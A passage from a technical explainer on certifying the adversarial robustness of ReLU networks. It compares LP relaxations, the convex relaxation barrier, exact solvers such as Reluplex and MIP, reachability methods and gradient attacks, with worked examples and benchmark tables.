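& h=z \text{ for always-on neurons},\qquad h=0 \text{ for always-off neurons},\\
& \text{the three inequalities above for unstable neurons},
\end{aligned}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the last-layer weights and bias that give the margin. Every input in the ball satisfies these constraints, with $z$ and $h$ set to the values that the network computes. The program's minimum therefore can't exceed the true minimum margin, and a positive minimum certifies $\epsilon$. The bound can be loose because the constraints also allow combinations of $z$ and $h$ that no input produces.

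An $\ell_1$ ball still gives a linear program, with one extra variable per input for the size of its change. An $\ell_2$ ball is round, so no finite set of linear constraints describes it exactly. The problem is still convex, but Weng and colleagues therefore used a solver for quadratically constrained programs, which is usually slower than a linear programming solver.

### One program per class or two per neuron

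The triangles depend on $l$ and $u$, so the hidden neurons' intervals must be computed first. Weng and colleagues tested two ways to do this. Their LP variant takes the intervals from Fast-Lin and solves a linear program only for the margin. LP-Full also uses linear programs to compute the intervals, working forward through the layers and solving two for each hidden neuron, one to minimize $z$ and one to maximize it. The first hidden layer needs no programs because the closed form already gives its exact ranges.

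To test untargeted robustness on a ten-class network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, LP solves nine programs per radius and LP-Full solves $2\times1{,}024+9=2{,}057$. Over 15 steps of bisection, the totals are 135 and 30,855. Even LP was at least 33 times slower than the faster of Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip in the 2018 tests.

With one hidden layer, LP and LP-Full should give the same answer, since both use exact intervals for that layer. They do agree in the $\ell_\infty$ norm on the smallest digit network in the 2018 tests, where the average radius for random targets is 0.0319. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the reported averages are 0.756 and 0.918, so the two runs must have differed in something besides the hidden intervals.

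LP-Full also has a property that Fast-Lin lacks, which is that its bound never rises as the ball grows. A triangle for a smaller interval always lies inside the triangle for a larger one, so a larger ball only adds possibilities. Bisection therefore can't miss a larger radius that would pass. In the one-input network used earlier to show that Fast-Lin's test can fail at one radius and pass at a larger one,

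$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)+0.05,$$

both neurons have positive weights. Minimizing pushes them onto the two lower edges of their triangles, which are the ReLU itself, and the program returns the exact minimum of 0.05 at every radius.

### Why the two-neuron network gains nothing

For the two-neuron network with hidden neurons $z_1=x_1+x_2+0.5$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2+0.5$ and margin $g=h_1-h_2+1$, the LP certifies an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.445, the same as Fast-Lin. At $\epsilon=0.4$, for example, both neurons range from $-0.3$ to $1.3$, and the upper lines have slope $d=0.8125$.

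The second neuron lowers the margin, so it gets the upper line, which is the same in both methods. For the first neuron, any line $az_1$ with $a$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. This gives

$$g\ge(a-d)\,x_1+(a+d)\,x_2+0.5a+0.35,$$

and the worst input in the box then gives the following bounds:

| Slope $a$ of the lower line | Bound on $g$ at $\epsilon=0.4$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 |
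| 0.8125 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

The best slope is exactly $d$, where $x_1$ drops out, and that is the slope Fast-Lin uses.

The LP uses both lower edges of the triangle at once, but here it does no better than a single line. At the input $(-0.1,-0.4)$, the constraints allow $h_1=0$ and $h_2\approx0.894$, which gives a margin of 0.106. The LP's minimum is therefore at most 0.106, and the Fast-Lin bound already shows that it is no smaller. The same argument works at every radius above 0.25.

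The best slope depends on the norm. In the $\ell_2$ norm, it is about 0.92 near the certified radius, while Fast-Lin uses 0.86. Solving the linear program exactly raises the $\ell_2$ radius from 0.4854 to 0.4855.

### Any dual solution is a certificate

Every linear program has a dual, which is the problem of finding the best proof of a bound. A dual solution assigns a weight to each constraint, nonnegative for inequalities and of either sign for equations. We multiply each constraint by its weight and add the results. If all the variables cancel, this gives a lower bound on the margin.

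A weighted sum of true inequalities is true, so any such choice of weights is a valid certificate, even if the bound it gives is loose. The best choice gives exactly the LP's minimum. In the example, giving weight $a$ to $h_1\ge z_1$ and weight $1-a$ to $h_1\ge0$ yields $h_1\ge az_1$. Each row of the table and every Fast-Lin bound is therefore a dual solution.

Salman and colleagues point out that we can therefore stop a solver for the dual at any time and keep a valid bound. If we stop a solver for the original minimization early, its current value may still be above the minimum, so we can't rely on it as a certificate.

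### The same procedure from two derivations

Wong and Kolter started from the triangle LP and looked for good dual solutions without running a solver. They found that the dual can be computed by a network of its own, very similar to the backward pass that computes gradients:

1. Start at the output with $-w$, the negative of the margin's weights.
2. Multiply by the transposed weight matrix to reach the previous layer.
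3. Keep the values of always-on neurons and set those of always-off neurons to zero. For an unstable neuron, multiply a positive value by $u/(u-l)$ and a negative value by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the input, then combine the results in a closed-form bound.

Every choice of the $\alpha$ values gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the LP's minimum for the given hidden intervals. The values computed in this pass are Fast-Lin's accumulated coefficients with the sign reversed. A neuron with a positive value therefore lowers the margin and is bounded by its upper line. For the other neurons, $\alpha$ is the slope of the lower line.

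Wong and Kolter then fix $\alpha=u/(u-l)$, so step 3 multiplies positive and negative values by the same number, as Fast-Lin's diagonal matrix $D^{(k)}$ does. The remaining terms also match, including the loss $\epsilon\|A^{(0)}\|_q$ and the shifts for unstable neurons. Weng and colleagues say the two frameworks "coincidentally produce the same procedure" for the layer bounds.

Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for speed. Wong and Kolter also wanted a linear backward pass, and they add that the parallel slope is the largest $\alpha$ that doesn't worsen the bound through an extra penalty term. That doesn't single out this value, because a lower line through the origin needs no shift and the penalty is therefore zero for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The best value depends on the rest of the network, as the table shows.

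### The convex relaxation barrier

If Fast-Lin is one feasible solution to this problem, the optimal solution might be much better. Salman and colleagues measured how much better. They describe a framework in which a verifier replaces each activation with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over the neuron's interval. The framework includes Fast-Lin, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's method, DeepZ, Neurify and DeepPoly. For ReLU networks, no method in the framework can give tighter bounds than LP-Full.

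Taking the dual of the exact problem without first relaxing the ReLUs, as Dvijotham and colleagues did in 2018, does not get around this. Salman and colleagues prove that it gives the same optimum as the triangle LP.

LP-Full was so slow that the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The study solved around 100 million linear programs in total. A network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 programs per image, so at 10 seconds each, ten images would take about 11 days on one machine.

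In the first experiment, they bounded the robust error on MNIST, which is the share of test images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. An exact solver with a one-hour limit gave a range for the true value, and the bounds from Wong and Kolter's procedure stand in for Fast-Lin's:

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Range from exact solver | LP-Full bound | Wong–Kolter bound |
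|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the Wong–Kolter bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the normally trained network, the exact solver proved robustness for at least 12.9% of the test images that LP-Full couldn't certify. No other method in the framework can certify those images either. Salman and colleagues conclude that LP-Full doesn't significantly close the gap. That is fair if the aim is to reach the exact answer, but the improvement isn't negligible, since LP-Full removes between 35% and 40% of the excess in the Wong–Kolter bound in the first row.

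The second experiment searched for the largest certified radius on ten images per data set and compared it with an upper bound from projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterated attack. Some of the average $\ell_\infty$ radii for MNIST, in thousandths, were:

| Network and training | Wong–Kolter | LP | LP-Full | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, normal | 15.0 | 16.3 | 18.9 | 52.7 |
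| Deeper convolutional, normal | 6.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 43.3 |
| Nine hidden layers of 500, adversarial | 20.8 | 22.0 | 28.5 | 129.5 |
| Small convolutional, on the bound | 153.2 | 160.8 | 160.8 | 226.7 |

In the first three rows, most of the improvement comes from tightening the hidden intervals. Solving one linear program at the output adds 5% to 9% to the radius, and solving one for every neuron brings the total gain to between 26% and 43%. The search for the LP radii had a tolerance of 5% of the Wong–Kolter radius, so the experiment could barely measure the smallest gains. PGD may also have missed closer adversarial examples, so the relaxation may not account for the whole remaining gap.

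The last row of each table suggests that the barrier matters less for networks trained to do well on such a bound. It is a serious obstacle to certifying a network already trained in the ordinary way.

Lipschitz certificates are outside the framework and can certify a larger radius than LP-Full. One example is the margin $g=1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ under $\ell_1$ perturbations around the origin. An attacker with a budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon$, so $r_0=1$. No component of the gradient exceeds 1 in absolute value, so Fast-Lip certifies the full radius. The triangle LP relaxes each neuron separately, and its lower bound on the margin is $1-(n+1)\epsilon/2$, which certifies a radius of only 0.18 for ten inputs.

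### Constraints that use more information

The triangle relates $h$ only to $z$, not to the inputs that produced $z$. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) still relax one neuron at a time, but they relate its output to all of its inputs. They explicitly describe the tightest convex relaxation of the neuron when those inputs range over a box, and they build two polynomial-time verifiers on it.

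This is enough to solve the two-neuron network. At $\epsilon=0.4$, the second neuron satisfies

$$h_2\le x_1-0.625\,x_2+0.65$$

throughout the box. We only need to check the four corners, because a convex function that lies below a linear one at the corners of a box lies below it everywhere inside. With $h_1\ge z_1$, we get

$$g\ge z_1-(x_1-0.625\,x_2+0.65)+1=1.625\,x_2+0.85\ge0.2,$$

which is the exact minimum. The same construction works at larger radii and certifies the full 0.5. In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, which don't vary independently, so enclosing them in a box loses information again.

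Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that link several neurons in a layer. The hand derivation for the two-neuron network used one such constraint. At $\epsilon=0.4$ it is $h_2-h_1\le0.8$, which alone gives $g\ge0.2$.

The triangle relaxation can be loose even for the maximum of two numbers, which we can write as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. For inputs between 0 and 1, it gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the maximum never exceeds 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network for this function gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation, so rewriting the network doesn't help. Adding the constraint $h\le1-x_2$, which relates the ReLU's output $h$ to a second value in its layer, gives the exact bound of 1.

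Semidefinite relaxations capture interactions between neurons through products of their values. A ReLU with input $z$ has an output $h$ that satisfies $h\ge0$, $h\ge z$ and $h(h-z)=0$. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang replaced each product with a separate variable and required the matrix of these variables to have no negative eigenvalues, a condition the true products always satisfy. The matrix includes products of different neurons' values, so it constrains those neurons jointly. This relaxation isn't always tighter than the triangle LP, and Salman and colleagues note that the LP is tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

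These relaxations also take a lot of computation, and recent work tries to reduce it and to tighten the bounds. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) proposes a compromise between linear and semidefinite programs, in which the choice of neurons to couple determines the balance between tightness and running time. *(DNN)^2* (2026) observes that semidefinite bounds loosen as networks get wider and deeper, and tightens them by also requiring the entries of the matrix to be nonnegative. Its solver found the exact optimum in 95% of queries on a small test network. On small random networks, the tightened relaxation was exact in all but two instances. It is not yet known whether this carries over to large trained networks.

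### What no convex relaxation can do

Joint constraints make the bounds tighter, but they can't make them exact for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider the best relaxation that handles one layer at a time, with as many constraints between that layer's neurons as one likes. Their counterexample has two inputs between $-1$ and 1 and a first hidden layer

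$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1.5x_2-0.5),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+1.5x_2-0.5).$$

The second hidden layer computes $f=|h_1-1|+|h_2-1|$, using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

When $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both positive, their sum is $-2x_1-1$, which is at most 1, so $f$ is at least 1. If either is zero, its term contributes 1. Hence $f\ge1$ for every input. But the first layer can output both $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and any convex set containing these points also contains their midpoint $(1,1)$, where $f=0$. The relaxation therefore includes that point, so its lower bound is at most 0.

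If the margin is $f-0.5$, the network has no adversarial example in the box, but no relaxation of this kind can prove that. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

Constraints that span several layers don't remove the problem. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, even the best relaxation that treats that share of consecutive layers jointly fails on some network. They insert layers that pass their input through unchanged, so that the joint constraints no longer reach from one part of the network to the other. They formalized all their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

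They also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version for which the best layerwise relaxation gives exact bounds. But the construction clips the output to its true range, so that range must be known beforehand.

These results hold however much time the relaxation takes. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* gives a further limit for polynomial-time methods, assuming P ≠ NP. It builds networks from formulas with $m$ clauses, each network four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1. It is NP-hard to tell whether such a network's minimum output is 0 or nearly $m/8$, so any polynomial-time lower bound must be off by almost $m/8$ on some of these networks.

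An exact answer for every network requires splitting the problem into cases. In the two-neuron network, one split is enough. If the second neuron is off, the margin is at least 1. If it is on, then $h_2=z_2$ and $h_1\ge z_1$, so $g\ge1+2x_2$, which is positive for every radius below 0.5. Larger networks may need exponentially many cases, but a tighter relaxation can settle a case while some of its neurons are still unstable. Mao and colleagues prove that in the worst case their multi-neuron relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. However, each case takes longer to bound with the multi-neuron relaxation.

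## Exact solvers, reachability methods and attacks as yardsticks

A certified radius alone doesn't show how close it is to $r_0$. An exact solver computes $r_0$ if it finishes. A reachability tool gives another certified lower bound, which can show that the first one could be larger, but not how much larger. An attack gives an upper bound on $r_0$, which limits how far the certified radius can be below $r_0$.

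### Reluplex: simplex with repairs and splits

Reluplex decides whether an $\ell_\infty$ ball contains an input with a margin of zero or less. It gives every hidden neuron two variables, the pre-activation $z$ and the output $h$, and at first leaves out the requirement that $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The remaining constraints are linear, so the simplex method can find values that satisfy them. Reluplex then repairs the neurons that violate $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ one at a time by changing $h$ or $z$, and takes further simplex steps to restore any linear constraint that the repair broke. If every neuron meets the requirement, Reluplex has found an adversarial example.

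Repairs can go on without end, so when Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into one case with the neuron on ($h=z\ge0$) and one with it off ($h=0$, $z\le0$). The ball is safe if the linear constraints have no solution in any of the cases.

For the two-neuron network with margin $g=h_1-h_2+1$, Fast-Lin's bound is slightly negative at radius 0.45. Simplex may return the input $(0,0)$ with $h_1=0$ and $h_2=1$, which gives $g=0$. Both pre-activations are 0.5, however, so neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ equals its neuron's ReLU output. Moving the input to $(0.25,-0.25)$ raises $z_2$ to 1 and fixes the second neuron, but the first still has $z_1=0.5$ and $h_1=0$. Raising $h_1$ to 0.5 while keeping $g\le0$ would require $h_2\ge1.5$, but $z_2$ can't exceed 1.4 in this ball. Lowering $z_1$ to zero while $z_2$ stays at 1 would require $x_2=-0.5$, outside the ball. Splitting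 on the second neuron ends the search, because the margin is positive in both resulting cases, which are the two from the end of the previous section.

Each split also narrows the intervals of other neurons. On the 300-ReLU collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the rest. They tested robustness at five input points of one network. For one point, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved radius 0.025 safe in 609 seconds, so $r_0$ lies between 0.025 and 0.05. For another, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1, since larger balls leave more neurons unstable. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks.

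### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming hands the case splits to a general-purpose optimizer. Each unstable neuron gets a binary variable $a$, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and four inequalities:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

With $a=0$, the third inequality forces $h$ to zero, and the second then requires $z\le0$. With $a=1$, the fourth gives $h\le z$, so $h=z$. These are called "big-M" inequalities because they use a large enough constant, here $u$ or $-l$, to make a constraint have no effect when it shouldn't apply.

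The solver begins by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on $h$ meet at $a=(z-l)/(u-l)$, which allows $h$ to rise to $u(z-l)/(u-l)$. This is the upper edge of the triangle from the previous section, so the solver's first step is the LP relaxation. If the smallest margin in this relaxation is positive, the ball is safe. Otherwise the solver creates two programs, one with a binary variable fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1. It solves both and continues branching until every branch is safe or one contains an adversarial example. It can also minimize the distance to an adversarial example directly. If it runs out of time, its best proven bound is still valid.

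Tight bounds $l$ and $u$ can reduce the number of binary variables, because a neuron with $l\ge0$ or $u\le0$ needs none. They also shrink the triangles of the remaining neurons, so the solver can close branches earlier. In the two-neuron network at radius 0.4, $l=-0.3$ and $u=1.3$, and the first relaxation gives a margin of at least 0.106, so the solver stops without branching. Some earlier programs used the larger absolute value for both bounds, which here gives $-1.3$ and 1.3. The relaxation's minimum then falls to $-0.05$, and the solver has to branch.

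The effect is far greater in real networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured it on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. With separate $l$ and $u$, computing the bounds took an average of 3.4 seconds per image, and solving the main program took 0.08 seconds. With symmetric bounds, the same steps took 4,465 and 133 seconds.

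To get good bounds with little computation, they start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for neurons whose status is still undetermined. They note that methods requiring an intermediate amount of computation, including Fast-Lin's, could shorten this stage further. A fast incomplete bound can therefore be used within an exact solver as well as compared with one.

The table gives some of their results, with a solver time limit of 20 minutes per image. The last column is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within the radius. A range means the solver ran out of time on some images.

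| Network and training | $\ell_\infty$ radius | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Mean time | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial examples | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, Wong–Kolter bound | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial examples | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
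| MNIST, large convolutional, Wong–Kolter bound | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, Wong–Kolter bound | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 77.29–77.60% |

Network size alone is a poor predictor of solving time. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one takes 39 times as long as the other. Solving time also depends on the number of unstable neurons and on how many rival classes the bounds rule out before the main program starts. The bounds ruled out an average of 6.9 of the nine rival classes for the residual network and none for the network with one hidden layer.

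All of these networks were trained to be more robust, so the record of 107,496 ReLUs doesn't carry over to normally trained ones. The only normally trained networks for which Tjeng and colleagues computed exact radii were the Fast-Lin paper's digit classifiers with 20 neurons per layer. Their method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex was in that paper, although on a different machine. They also found the exact $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ radii, which the Fast-Lin paper lacks.

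Katz and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. Reluplex solved each of eight simple queries about the collision-avoidance networks in 2 to 93 seconds, while the commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three and timed out after four hours on the other five, which required splitting. Tjeng and colleagues also used Gurobi, but on different networks and queries, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, tests by Tjeng and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement came from tighter bounds.

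### Pushing a set through the layers

A reachability method starts with the whole ball and computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from it. If the margin is positive throughout this set, the ball is safe. Applying a layer's weights to a set is usually easier than applying the ReLU, because the ReLU bends the set wherever a neuron switches between inactive and active.

The exact method cuts the set of possible pre-activations along the planes where one of them is zero and treats each on/off pattern separately. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves that the result after each layer is a union of polyhedra. In the two-neuron network at radius 0.4, the possible pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ form a diamond with corners $(1.3,0.5)$, $(0.5,1.3)$, $(-0.3,0.5)$ and $(0.5,-0.3)$. The two neurons are never both off, and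 the ReLUs flatten the two corners that extend past the axes onto those axes. The smallest margin over the resulting set is the true minimum, 0.2. In larger networks the number of pieces can double with each unstable neuron.

Approximate methods keep a single set of a convenient shape and enlarge it to cover the bent one:

- A box stores one interval per neuron. This is interval arithmetic, which forgets how the neurons depend on each other.
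- A zonotope is a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a coefficient between $-1$ and 1. Applying weights only means multiplying the center and the generators. As *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (2020) notes, a ReLU can turn a zonotope into a non-convex set, so an approximation has to follow.
- A star set also has a center and generators, but its coefficients can satisfy any set of linear inequalities. It can therefore use the full triangle for each unstable neuron, and *NNV* (2020), which describes a tool built on star sets, notes that they are easier to map and cut than general polyhedra. Finding a neuron's range then requires solving linear programs.

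Fast-Lin has a direct counterpart in this family. DeepZ, a zonotope method from 2018, encloses each unstable ReLU between the two parallel lines that Fast-Lin uses. With slope $d=u/(u-l)$ and gap $-dl$, it writes

$$h=d\,z+\tfrac12(-dl)(1+e),\qquad -1\le e\le1,$$

where $e$ is the coefficient of a new generator. For the two-neuron network at radius 0.4, with $x_1=0.4e_1$ and $x_2=0.4e_2$, the margin becomes

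$$g=1+0.65\,e_2+0.121875\,e_3-0.121875\,e_4.$$

The coefficient $e_1$ has cancelled. The worst values of the other three give $1-0.65-0.24375=0.10625$, which is exactly the Fast-Lin bound.

| Set | Treatment of an unstable ReLU | Equivalent bound | Smallest margin at radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | interval | interval arithmetic | −0.3 |
| Zonotope | two parallel lines | Fast-Lin | 0.106 |
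| Star set | triangle | LP-Full | 0.106 |
| Union of polytopes | exact split | none needed | 0.2 |

DeepPoly (2019) works much like CROWN, choosing the lower slope separately for each neuron. *SoK* rates zonotopes as equally efficient but slightly less tight, though which is tighter depends on the network. In this example, DeepPoly's rule of choosing slope 1 whenever $u>|l|$ gives a margin bound of 0.05, less than half of the zonotope's.

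### How Fast-Lin compares with reachability tools

In their 2018 paper, Weng and colleagues used Reluplex as their exact baseline and also compared their certificates with linear programs and operator norms. They didn't run any set-propagation tool. The closest to a direct comparison with one is in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey with its own implementations of many methods.

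One study divided the width of the interval each method gives for every neuron by the true width, found by mixed-integer programming. One network was an MNIST classifier with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, tested around one image at radius 0.004. The other had the same number and size of hidden layers, but random weights and a single input. The triangle LP usually gave the tightest intervals, followed by zonotopes and the Wong–Kolter procedure, which Fast-Lin also uses, then symbolic intervals, and finally boxes.

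| Method | Time, MNIST network | Time, random network |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.1 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Wong–Kolter procedure | 1.1 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Zonotopes | 8.7 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Triangle LP | 30 s | 2.3 s |

Zonotopes were slower with 784 inputs and faster with one, probably because they carry a generator for each input through every layer. Liu and colleagues wrote their code to be readable rather than fast, so the times are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

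The zonotope and Wong–Kolter intervals were identical. Liu and colleagues found this surprising and left open whether one can prove it, but the proof is short for the DeepZ step above. Both methods write each quantity as a linear function of the input plus a slack term for each unstable neuron, and each slack term ranges from zero to that neuron's gap. Fast-Lin picks the worst end of each range by the sign of the term's coefficient, and a zonotope adds up the absolute values of its generators, which gives the same bounds. If the intervals agree in one layer, so do the slopes and gaps, and therefore the intervals in the next layer. This holds only for $\ell_\infty$ balls, because a zonotope can't represent an $\ell_2$ ball exactly, whereas Fast-Lin only has to change the dual norm.

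The survey tested its own implementations on a collision-avoidance query with three of the five inputs fixed. Wong–Kolter proved the property in 0.4 milliseconds and Reluplex in 49 minutes, while Fast-Lin hit the 24-hour limit. Wong–Kolter and Fast-Lin use the same bounds, so the search loop around them, not the Fast-Lin method, probably caused the timeout. The survey's implementations of Reluplex and exact reachability did not finish any of 150 MNIST robustness queries within 2,500 seconds.

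*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits AI2 with the first use of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks. AI2 can work with several zonotopes at once, and *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives an example in which two zonotopes prove a property that one cannot. Another option is to switch to an exact method when the approximate one fails. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how RefineZono and RefinePoly first run DeepZ or DeepPoly, then reuse the resulting intervals in a mixed-integer program.

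Both approximate methods are still in use, and *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses them as baselines. In one MNIST test with 750,000 queries, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found DeepPoly 8 times slower than DeepZ and 9.5 times slower than boxes.

### How the attacks search

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from 2017, looks for a small change that makes the margin zero or less. In its $\ell_2$ form, with two classes, it minimizes

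$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\big(g(x_0+\delta),\,0\big)$$

by gradient descent. The second term lowers the margin while it is positive and vanishes afterward, leaving only the pressure to shrink $\delta$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them. In the two-neuron network, $c=0.3$ is too small, and the search stops at $(0,-0.3)$, where the margin is still 0.4. Any $c$ of at least 0.5 leads to $(0,-0.5)$, the nearest adversarial example. The attack finds a suitable $c$ by bisection.

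For the $\ell_1$ norm, Weng and colleagues used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds $\beta\|\delta\|_1$ to this objective. After each gradient step, it moves every coordinate of $\delta$ toward zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. The resulting perturbations change fewer pixels and tend to have a smaller $\ell_1$ norm.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works at a fixed radius $\epsilon$. From a random point in the ball, it repeatedly takes a step that lowers the margin and moves the result back into the ball if it has left. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, each step is

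$$x\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(x-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla g(x))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and "clip" limits each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. To get an upper bound on $r_0$, one repeats the attack at different radii.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, has become a standard ensemble of attacks for testing robustness. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores. An image counts as vulnerable if any of the four succeeds. Because Square Attack needs no gradients, it can succeed where gradient masking makes the other three fail.

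### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack tests only the points it visits. Consider a network with one input and the margin

$$g(x)=0.1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

At $x_0=0$ the margin is 1.1 and decreases to the left. Gradient descent from $x_0$ therefore moves left and stops at $x=-1$, where the margin is 0.1 and the gradient becomes zero. It never reaches the nearest adversarial point, which is on the right, where the margin rises to 1.6 before falling to zero at $x=r_0=1.3$. At radius 1.5, PGD succeeds only if its random starting point lies to the right of 0.5, which happens a third of the time. More starting points improve the chance of success, but no finite number of failures proves that the ball is safe.

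The same thing happens in trained networks. Tjeng and colleagues used an exact solver on a convolutional digit classifier trained for an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.4, and found that 48.98% of the test images were misclassified or had an adversarial example. With PGD, the figure was 39.22%. The network misclassifies 26.13% of the unperturbed images, so PGD missed about 43% of the correctly classified images that were vulnerable. It was most likely to miss those whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball.

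### Reading the gap between attack and certificate

When an attack finds an adversarial example at 0.12 and the certificate is 0.03, the ratio of 4 is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{\text{attack}}{\text{certificate}}=\frac{\text{attack}}{r_0}\times\frac{r_0}{\text{certificate}}.$$

The first is the fault of the attack and the second of the bound. Without an exact solver, any split between them is possible.

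We can separate the two when the exact solver finishes. Tjeng and colleagues did this for the share of images that were vulnerable or misclassified, using four convolutional digit classifiers with the same architecture. Each classifier was trained with the Wong–Kolter bound at its own radius, and the certified figures come from that bound.

| $\ell_\infty$ radius | PGD | Exact | Certified | Missed by PGD | Lost by the bound |
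|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 0.27 points | 1.44 points |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 1.14 points | 6.82 points |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 3.09 points | 9.24 points |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 9.76 points | 13.51 points |

The bound accounts for most of the gap in every row, but the attack's share grows from 16% at the smallest radius to 42% at the largest. Attributing the whole gap to the bound is therefore a fair approximation at 0.1 but a bad one at 0.4. For networks too large to solve exactly, the practical test is to improve the attack and the verifier in turn. If a stronger attack finds closer adversarial examples, the old attack was weak. If a tighter verifier certifies a larger radius, the old bound was loose. If neither changes anything, the cause of the remaining gap is still unknown.

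## The 2018 benchmark and how to read it

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip with linear programs, operator norms, Reluplex, CLEVER and attacks on the same networks. The two fast bounds usually came close to the linear program's radius in a small fraction of the time. On deeper networks, though, they were far below the attacks' upper bounds. Some of the paper's headline figures come only from its smallest networks.

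### Networks, images and computers

All the networks are fully connected ReLU classifiers for MNIST digits or CIFAR color images. Layer counts include the output layer, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer. Two toy MNIST networks have two and three layers, with 20 neurons per hidden layer. The larger MNIST networks have two, three or four layers, with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. The CIFAR networks have five or six layers with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, or seven layers with 1,024.

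For each architecture, Weng and colleagues tried five learning rates and five weight decays (penalties on large weights) and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. They didn't select for robustness or tight bounds, so these are ordinary networks, except in a separate test of defenses.

The reported radii are averages over 100 test images, excluding any that the network misclassifies. Each image is tested with three targets (the runner-up class, a random class and the least likely class) and three norms. Two of the larger networks also have untargeted results. Every certified radius comes from a search of at most 15 steps. The upper bounds come from 3,000 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack in the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, and 2,000 iterations of the elastic-net attack in the $\ell_1$ norm. Weng and colleagues chose CW for $\ell_\infty$ because it usually found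 smaller distortions than projected gradient descent.

All times are per image on a single thread of a 2.0 GHz Intel Xeon processor. Weng and colleagues ran Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip in Python with the NumPy and Numba libraries, and solved the linear programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver. They turned off parallel computation in both.

### Toy networks with exact answers

Reluplex finished only on the two toy networks. For the three-layer one, which has 40 hidden neurons, the average $\ell_\infty$ results for random targets were:

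| Method | Radius | Share of exact radius | Time per image |
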